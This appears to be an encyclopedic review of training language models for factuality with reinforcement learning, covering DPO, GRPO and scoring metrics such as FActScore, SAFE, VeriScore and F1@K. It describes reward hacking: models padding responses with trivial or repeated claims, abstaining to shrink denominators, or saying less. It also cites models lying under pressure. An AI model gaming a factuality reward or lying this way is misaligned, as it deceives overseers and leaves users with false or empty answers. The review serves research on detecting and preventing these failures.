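# Training language models to be factual with reinforcement learning: history and known failure modes

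## What does it mean to train a language model to be factual?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Such programs can answer questions, summarise documents and write software, but they also produce fluent, false sentences, which researchers call hallucinations. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to make hallucinations rarer by scoring a model's outputs for accuracy and training the model to score higher. A persistent difficulty with this approach is that a model can usually raise its accuracy score by saying less.

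### Hallucination, factuality, faithfulness and honesty

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" from machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, through summarisation to its looser present use. For most of the training research, a hallucination can be defined as a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported.

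A language model's output is factual if it agrees with the world, as judged against reliable sources, and faithful if it agrees with a document supplied to the model, whether or not that document is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarising models, illustrates the difference with a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful to the passage even though the claim is false. Calling water odorless instead would be factual but unfaithful. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers treat the source document as the standard of fact, which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing.

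The distinction between faithfulness and factuality matters in practice because summarisers add information that is not in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which is not in the article, but also invented a politician named Zac Goldwin. Maynez and colleagues call material that is not in the source an extrinsic hallucination, and a distortion of what is in the source an intrinsic one. Their annotators read summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Faithfulness was therefore a reasonable proxy for factuality in the summarisers of 2020, but it is a weaker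 proxy for models with more world knowledge, because more of their unsupported additions are likely to be true.

A reward designer has to choose which standard of factuality to apply. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark this as a hallucination, while someone working on general question answering would accept it, so the same answer could earn opposite rewards. They propose fixing a reference world and a rule for which source to trust when sources conflict. A response then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Their definition treats claims that nobody can check as unknown, whereas automatic factuality scores often give such claims no credit.

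Honesty differs from factuality because it concerns whether a model's statements match what it "believes". In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a belief operationally, as the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions, and then pressure the model to state something else. Suppose a model correctly answers, when asked plainly, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, but writes a different figure in a press statement because the prompt pushes it to. The model is lying, even though its knowledge is accurate. A model that believes a wrong figure and repeats it is mistaken but honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A reward that compares claims with an encyclopedia penalises mistakes and lies alike, because it doesn't measure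 belief.

### Why predicting text does not favour truth

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. The loss for each passage is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, whether or not the passage is true, and training adjusts the model to make the total loss small.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence with the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, which is Paris. A model that almost always responds "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but it would assign almost no probability to the wordings used in the training text. If it gives "He was born in Paris" a probability of one in a million, its loss on that sentence is 13.8. A second model spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica. If it gives the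 same sentence a probability of one in a hundred, its loss is only 4.6. The second model predicts the text better, even though it gives the wrong birthplace more often.

One might suppose that cleaner training text would cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that it would not, at least for the model that pretraining produces. They turn the language model into a classifier that labels a sentence valid when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and an error otherwise. They test this classifier on an equal mix of true sentences and random plausible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

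2 × (the classifier's error rate) − (number of valid sentences ÷ number of possible errors) − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is normally small after pretraining. Birthdays show the bound at work. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. For a birthday absent from the training text the classifier can only guess, its error rate approaches one half, and the bound approaches certainty of error. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would escape all of this, but it would be useless as a model of text, and pretraining steers away from it.

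In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them, usually with the same loss as before. The training text is better, but the model is still learning to imitate, and it gets no correction when it makes errors that are not in the examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own responses. The model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), writes a response. A person or a program gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. With a suitable scoring rule, "idk, probably Paris?" can earn the full reward and Antarctica none, regardless of how often either appears in the training text.

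*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They assume that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the policy on the fitted reward. Factuality training can follow the same steps but replace the human judgement with a fact-check.

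### The objective and its solution

A policy free to chase reward without limit tends to find whatever quirks the reward has. Most methods therefore charge it for moving away from where it started:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting model. E denotes an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over those same responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from π₀. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

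The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model answers "Paris" with probability 0.4, answers "Beijing" with probability 0.4 and declines to answer with probability 0.2, and that "Paris" earns a reward of 1 while the other two responses earn 0. If β is 0.5, the multiplier for "Paris" is e², about 7.4, and the new probabilities are 0.83 for "Paris", 0.11 for "Beijing" and 0.06 for declining. If β is 0.1, the probability of "Paris" is more than 0.999.

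The formula has two consequences for factuality. First, a response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, so the method only redistributes probability among responses the model could already produce. Second, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. This reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an admission of ignorance, so "Beijing" remains exactly twice as likely as declining to answer.

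The penalty can also be weaker than it looks. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a factuality reward of 0 or 1 and set β to 0.001 for one of their models. In theory, the multiplier for a correct response is then e to the power 1,000. Training ends long before the policy reaches that point, and they also stopped a run if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Much of the restraint on the policy must therefore come from stopping early.

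### Learning from pairs: DPO

Nobody can compute the solution directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the preference model in RLHF needs only that difference. Writing y⁺ for the better response in a pair and y⁻ for the worse, the loss is

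−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

The loss compares how much the probability of each response has changed since training began, and it falls as the better response gains relative to the worse one. At the start, neither probability has changed, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better response while halving that of the worse, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, so Tian and colleagues could apply it to pairs that an automatic checker had ranked for accuracy.

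The loss depends only on which response in each pair is better, not on how much better it is or why. If the more accurate response is usually also the shorter one, the data do not indicate whether the policy should learn to be accurate or brief.

### Learning from groups: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses scores instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it as a less resource-intensive variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, and credits responses that score above the estimate. GRPO drops that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this avoids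 keeping an extra full set of model weights in memory.

Take four answers to one question, the first correct and the others wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Minus the group mean (0.25) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Divided by the standard deviation (0.43) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The last row holds the advantages. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answer with a weight of 1.73 and lowers the probability of every token in each wrong answer with a weight of 0.58. A clipping rule limits the incentive to shift any token's probability far in one update, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

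When all the answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update depends on the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k correct answers out of G, this is √(k(G−k))/G, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. If a model is right a quarter of the time, about a third of its groups of four would be unanimous. On questions that the model almost never gets right, most of the computation is wasted. The variant DAPO discards unanimous groups, and another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation.

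Even with right-or-wrong rewards, that division gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions than leaving it out would, a bias that Dr. GRPO removes. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a large collection of mathematics problems, it raises these questions' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. With graded scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread also erases the scale of the differences, so four answers scoring 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 receive exactly the advantages in the table. If the score is the share of claims that a fallible checker accepted, a difference of one percentage point may be noise, but training treats it like the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

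### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning the policy trains on a fixed set of responses that developers collected beforehand. GRPO is online because it scores new responses from the policy as the policy changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference as a matter of degree, measured by the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online if that model is updated after every step, offline if it is never updated, and semi-online for anything in between.

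An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 47.4% of a set of mathematics problems at the start and 53.7% after offline DPO. DPO with a refresh every 100 steps reached 58.9%, and fully online DPO and GRPO both came within a point of that. The gap was wider on open-ended requests. According to one automatic judge, the win rate on a standard comparison was 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% after offline DPO, 75.2% after GRPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Fresh samples seem to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* offers a plausible reason. Early in training the policy still resembles the model that wrote the stored responses, but later it does not, so those responses no longer contain the mistakes it is making. However, neither project measured factuality, and an online method, unlike an offline one, needs thousands of rewards during training, each ready within seconds.

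### Reward hacking

A reward for factuality must also remain a good measure of factuality when a model is trained to maximise it. Reward hacking means raising the reward without delivering what it was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings, even though this makes the student body worse.

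Skalse and colleagues call a stand-in reward hackable with respect to the true reward if some policy scores higher than another on the stand-in but lower on the true reward. They prove that, when every possible policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so provides no training signal, or if both rank all policies identically. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but whether training will produce it is an empirical question. In the experiments they cite, both rewards often rise together for a while before the true one drops.

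### Why facts are harder to reward than sums

Reward hacking is harder in mathematics and code because a program can check the result. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched a reference and 0 if it didn't, using software that recognises 2/4 and 1/2 as the same number. For code, a computer can run the program against a set of tests. A wrong final answer seldom passes these checks. However, answer-matching cannot easily grade proofs, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to leave out problems that ask for them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented working the same credit as a sound derivation.

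A biography several paragraphs long has no reference answer to match, so someone has to break it into claims and look each one up. Tian and colleagues cite figures showing that a professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes to check one generated biography, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. At that pace, checking them would take more than nine hours before the policy could learn from a single prompt. Automatic checkers are faster. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut the time for one of them from two minutes per response to under five seconds. But the checker is built on language models, which also misread evidence and hallucinate, so its verdicts have an error rate that a unit test does not.

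Unlike the answer to a sum, a biography can be incomplete as well as wrong. Even with faster and more accurate checking, missing facts would be much harder to count than false claims, because nobody has a list of every fact a biography should contain. If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a response with one true fact scores as well as a response with fifty, and a single fact is much easier to get right.

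## How is the factuality of an answer scored?

Long before anyone trained models for factuality, summarisation researchers scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which counts the words a machine's summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and both scores run from 0 to 1. Because they measure resemblance, a summary can score highly and still contradict the reference. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) shows this by adding "not" to the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". With one version as the reference for the other, ROUGE-1 is 0.93 and ROUGE-2 is 0.77.

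Maynez and colleagues measured how well such scores correlated with their annotators' judgments of summaries of BBC articles. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness was only 0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### Checking a summary against its source

An entailment classifier reads two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It can score a summary's faithfulness by comparing it with the article, without a reference summary. On the BBC summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness, about twice that of ROUGE-1. Maynez and colleagues also used it to choose among four systems' summaries of each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. But they noticed that a system could easily game the classifier by copying the article's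 first sentence, which would get a perfect score because an article always entails its own sentences.

Off-the-shelf classifiers had other faults. Huang, Feng and colleagues point out in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) that most had been trained on texts of a sentence or two, and that they tended to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. FactCC was a classifier trained specifically for summaries, using sentences from news articles corrupted by rule, for example by adding a negation or swapping a name. Rules cannot imitate every mistake a real summariser makes, and *FFCI* (2020) found a correlation of at most 0.04 between FactCC's scores and human judgements.

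Wang and colleagues instead score a summary by asking questions about it, in a method called QAGS. One model picks out names and noun phrases in the summary and writes questions that they answer. After filtering, 20 questions remain. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article, and the score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over the questions. In one example, a rugby report credits Joel Moon with his first try of the season, but the summary credits Kevin Sinfield. Asking who scored the try gives two different answers, which lowers the summary's score and shows where the error is.

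QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. The correlation for QAGS was only 0.17 on one-sentence BBC summaries, which reword their sources much more. A summary that copied the whole article would again get a perfect QAGS score.

Early studies disagreed about whether question answering or entailment worked better. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 for their question-answering check, far below entailment, while *FEQA* (2020) found question answering ahead and mostly no significant correlation for entailment. Maynez and colleagues suspected that errors compound, because questions generated from a hallucinated summary ask about hallucinated content, and the answering model may still produce a matching answer by chance. *TRUE* (2022) later compared the two approaches on 11 datasets and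 found both strong and complementary, so the earlier disagreement probably had more to do with the particular models and data than with the approaches themselves.

All of these checks need a source document, so they measure faithfulness. Most questions that people put to a chatbot come without one.

### Truthful and informative

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, including one about what happens if you smash a mirror. It judges each answer on both truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a true but irrelevant remark counts as truthful, and a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" to every question, though it would tell the user nothing. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raised.

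The best version of GPT-3 tested was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt significantly affected GPT-3's truthfulness but not the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, so the more cautious prompts seem mainly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

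To avoid judging every answer by hand, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model on their own verdicts. It agreed with human judgements of truthfulness 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training. However, it was trained to grade answers only to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers to any question.

### FActScore: one verdict per claim

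A single verdict is also too coarse for long responses. If one error makes a biography false, almost every biography is false, and a response with one mistake scores the same as one with twenty. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, moved the verdict from the response to the claim. Their automatic version has four steps:

1. A language model breaks each sentence of a biography into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each.
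2. A search program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page for each claim.
3. Another model reads the passages and judges the claim true or false.
4. The score for the response is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answered. For example, one sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia, listing three television programmes, yields eight claims. Human annotators marked four as supported, two as unsupported, and the last two as irrelevant because these only described programmes that Garcia had not appeared in. The human-scored version gives irrelevant claims no credit, so this sentence scores 50%. The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label and checks only whether the evidence supports each claim.

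Human checking set the standard for scoring factuality. Checking a biography took nine minutes and cost about $4 ($2,000 for 505 biographies), and each biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average. Pairs of checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system had written the text. Many of the disagreements had no clear answer, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. Wikipedia's page title calls him one, but the metal detector associated with him already existed. Cost is still an obstacle to human checking, and Chen and colleagues cite it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* as the reason they did no human validation.

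The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human FActScore for each of three commercial systems. These scores are averages, so wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. One version was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT's biographies, yet its F1 for identifying unsupported claims was 70.5%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged claims that were unsupported and the share of unsupported claims that were flagged.) Averages are enough to rank models, but reinforcement learning rewards individual responses, where there are far fewer errors to cancel out.

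FActScore measures only precision. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same, even though GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. Min and colleagues also found that accuracy falls towards the end of a biography, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. They recommended reporting the score together with the share of refusals and the average number of claims.

### SAFE and VeriScore: beyond biographies

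Wikipedia covers famous people well but has gaps elsewhere. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims about lesser-known people that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues released in 2024, checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE also adds two steps after extracting the claims. A model rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and then removes claims that are not relevant enough to check. SAFE came with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics to elicit long answers.

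SAFE's thorough checking is slow. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, and that it agreed with the majority of three human checkers 84.5% of the time. A simpler checker that made one search per claim instead of five agreed with the majority 89.3% of the time, possibly because extra search results distract the judging model. *FactAlign* (2024) saved money by replacing Google with Wikipedia. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

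Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE try to turn every sentence into claims, including sentences that nobody could check. For example, SAFE's extractor produced the claims "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also produced four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, so the same fact affected the score several times. VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Its extractor sees the neighbouring sentences, so it doesn't need the separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results.

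Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

In VeriScore's human study of the verification step, annotators read the search results for 320 claims and found that 176 were supported and only 9 were contradicted. The other 135 were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague. One claim, for example, mentioned "a systematic review" in a journal without identifying the review. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample were unconfirmed rather than shown to be false.

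### Why recall is hard, and F1@K

Precision is the share of a response's claims that are correct. Its natural partner is recall, the share of the facts that ought to be in the response that are actually there. Since nobody has a full list of those facts for an open question, SAFE and VeriScore use a number, K, in its place. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes K as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. For a response with T claims, of which S are supported:

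precision P = S / T

recall R = min( S / K, 1 )

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose K is 64. A response with five claims, all correct, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 5/64, or 0.08, so its F1@64 is about 0.14. A response with forty claims, 32 of them correct, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.50 and an F1@64 of about 0.62. Precision favours the short response and F1@64 strongly favours the long one. The choice of K can reverse the order:

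| Response | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, 5 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 40 claims, 32 correct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The formula also determines when guessing raises the expected score. When S is at most K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K). It follows that, while S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1@K. That threshold is 7% for the five-claim response and 31% for the forty-claim response. If the score were precision alone, adding a claim could lower the five-claim response's score but not raise it. Once a response has K supported claims, the score depends only on precision, and further detail gets no credit.

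Researchers choose K in different ways. *FactAlign* uses 100 and asks models for as many details as possible. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce in each domain, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. With a median, a model's score depends partly on which other models are tested. Using one K for a whole domain also means assuming that every question in it should get an equally long answer.

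Chen and colleagues therefore reject K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level. This count is easier to interpret, but it has no upper limit and gives important and trivial facts equal weight.

Other papers try to list the facts a response should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) supplies reference facts for 1,096 prompts, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts them from retrieved documents and gives more weight to important ones. Matching a response to such a list is difficult. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that several claims may jointly cover a single reference fact, so in principle a checker would have to consider every combination of claims, and forty claims have more than a trillion combinations. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that no flat list of facts can represent order or grouping.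 It uses structured targets instead, which resemble the question-specific checklists that some later rewards use.

### Short answers and the meaning of "hallucination rate"

Questions with one short answer avoid most of this. In SimpleQA, a widely used set of such questions, a language model compares each response with the known answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score still depends on how abstentions are counted. Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while model B answers only 40 of them and gets 30 right.

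| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 40% | 30% |
| Correct, out of attempted questions | 40% | 75% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 40% | 43% |
| Incorrect, out of all questions | 60% | 10% |
| Incorrect, out of attempted questions | 60% | 25% |

Leaving abstentions out of the denominator can make a model appear to improve. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested the published model from KnowRL, a training method that gives credit for abstaining. Its SimpleQA score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, close to the published gain. But the model declined most of the questions, and the metric excluded those refusals, which raised the score by shrinking the denominator.

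Either of the table's last two rows could be called a "hallucination rate", and the term has other meanings for long responses. Chen and colleagues use it for the share of claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported. Maynez and colleagues' figure of more than 70% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination. If 32 of a response's 40 claims are correct, its hallucination rate is 20% by the first of these definitions, while by the second the whole response counts as hallucinated. A reported fall in the hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator and how many claims or answers remain.

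### Win rate as a check on usefulness

A model can score well on both precision and detail and still be useless. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. To detect such failures, researchers use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, normally a language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Chen and colleagues have GPT-4o compare the trained model's responses with those of the model it started from, so a win rate below 50% indicates that training made the responses less helpful overall.

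A win rate depends on what the judge looks for. Chen and colleagues ask the judge about instruction-following, whereas *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks GPT-4.1 to rank responses by factuality and comprehensiveness. Neither method can replace checking claims, because language models cannot reliably tell whether a long response is accurate just by reading it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model QwQ 32B won 68% of comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B, even though its average precision was 13 points lower.

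### Inflating the score

A model can also raise a claim-based score without learning any new facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human" repeated ten times would have perfect precision. To see how much such tricks can raise the score, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims.

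| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 easily outscored an ordinary Mistral by making trivial claims. Repetition did not help GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. SAFE was vulnerable to the same tricks, and trivial claims raised Mistral's score from 61.7% to 84.8%.

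CORE, the correction that Jiang and colleagues propose, filters the claims between extraction and verification. It weights each claim by how surprising it is, given a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". The weight is minus the logarithm of the claim's estimated probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. CORE then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set entails another. This rule removes paraphrases, and only the selected claims go to the verifier.

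This also catches the subtler trick of listing every alternative. A response that says a coin landed heads and also says it landed tails would normally get half marks. CORE can keep only the combined claim that it landed both ways, which is false, so the response scores zero. The filter depends on entailment models, which make mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every trick. F1@K alone offers no protection, since 64 trivial but supported claims give a perfect F1@64.

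Irrelevant claims can also inflate the score. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims unrelated to the prompt from the responses of several trained models, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. These loopholes matter more when VeriScore or a similar metric is used as the reward, because training then reinforces responses that exploit them.

### Benchmarks in use in 2026

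Chen and colleagues evaluate on six sets of long-form prompts. Amatya and colleagues use two of those sets and add two with short answers.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual questions with one known answer | Short |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions about misconceptions | Short |
| Biography | Requests for biographies, from FActScore | Long |
| LongFact | GPT-4's prompts about specific things, often a subset of 250 | Long |
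| AlpacaFact | About 250 fact-seeking requests from a general instruction set | Long |
| FAVA | 141 information-seeking queries | Long |
| FactBench-Hard | 532 real chatbot prompts, selected for hallucinations | Long |
| Factory-Hard | Difficult prompts that people have verified | Long |

Two papers that use the same benchmark may still not be comparable. Amatya and colleagues examined five training methods and found no evaluation set that all five original papers had used. Three of the papers measured something like precision, one gave credit for refusals and one left refusals out. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same tests on all five methods, the choice of evidence source, the value of K and the judging model each changed the results more than any training method did.

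## Where did the approach begin?

Researchers first rewarded accuracy in summarisation, where each summary can be checked against its source document. By 2018, some were using reinforcement learning to train summarisers, with ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, as the reward. This raised ROUGE scores, but a reward for accuracy also had to depend on meaning.

### Entailment as a reward

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, built a reward from an entailment classifier. The classifier estimated the probability that the reference summary entailed each sentence of the model's summary, and the reward was the average of these probabilities. They also tried using the full article instead of the reference summary, but this worked less well, most likely because the classifier had been trained on much shorter texts. Using the reference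 summary is safe only if it follows from the article, and later work showed that it often does not.

Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, since a sentence that asserts little is easy to entail. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the score by a length ratio:

reward = average entailment probability × (length of generated summary ÷ length of reference summary)

Suppose the reference has 50 tokens. A 10-token summary with an average entailment probability of 0.9 scores 0.18, while a 50-token summary with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. The problem of models scoring well by saying less was already visible in 2018. The correction has its own weakness. The ratio of summary length to reference length has no upper limit, so a 100-token summary with a probability of 0.5 would score 1.0.

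The gains were small. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average entailment score was 27.2% for a model trained only to imitate, 28.2% for one trained on ROUGE and 29.0% for one trained on the entailment reward, so training on ROUGE alone gave more than half of the improvement. The best model overall was trained by alternating between the entailment reward and a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words. In 100 comparisons with an earlier summariser, human judges found the best model's summaries more relevant 55 times and less relevant 34 times. However, relevance was defined to include importance, correctness and lack of repetition, so these ratings do not measure accuracy separately.

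### Radiology reports

In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) described their work as the first attempt to optimise a summariser directly for factual correctness, although Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward had a similar aim. Their model summarised the findings that radiologists write after examining an X-ray, a task they chose because the relevant facts are few and fairly unambiguous. An earlier model had made factual errors in about 30% of these summaries.

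They extracted the facts with CheXpert, a rule-based program that determines from a chest X-ray report whether each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia, is present. They ran it on the model's summary and the radiologist's, and the score was the share of observations, from a subset of the 14, on which the two summaries agreed. In one example, the radiologist reports a pneumothorax (air around the lung). ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, is 0.77 for a summary that negates the pneumothorax finding but otherwise copies the radiologist's wording, and only 0.44 for a correct summary in different words. The correct summary scores higher when the extracted observations are compared instead.

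This score penalizes missing a disease as much as inventing one, so a model cannot avoid penalties by leaving diseases out. But a model that always reported a rare disease as absent would usually be right. For evaluation, Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each observation across all the test reports and averaged these scores.

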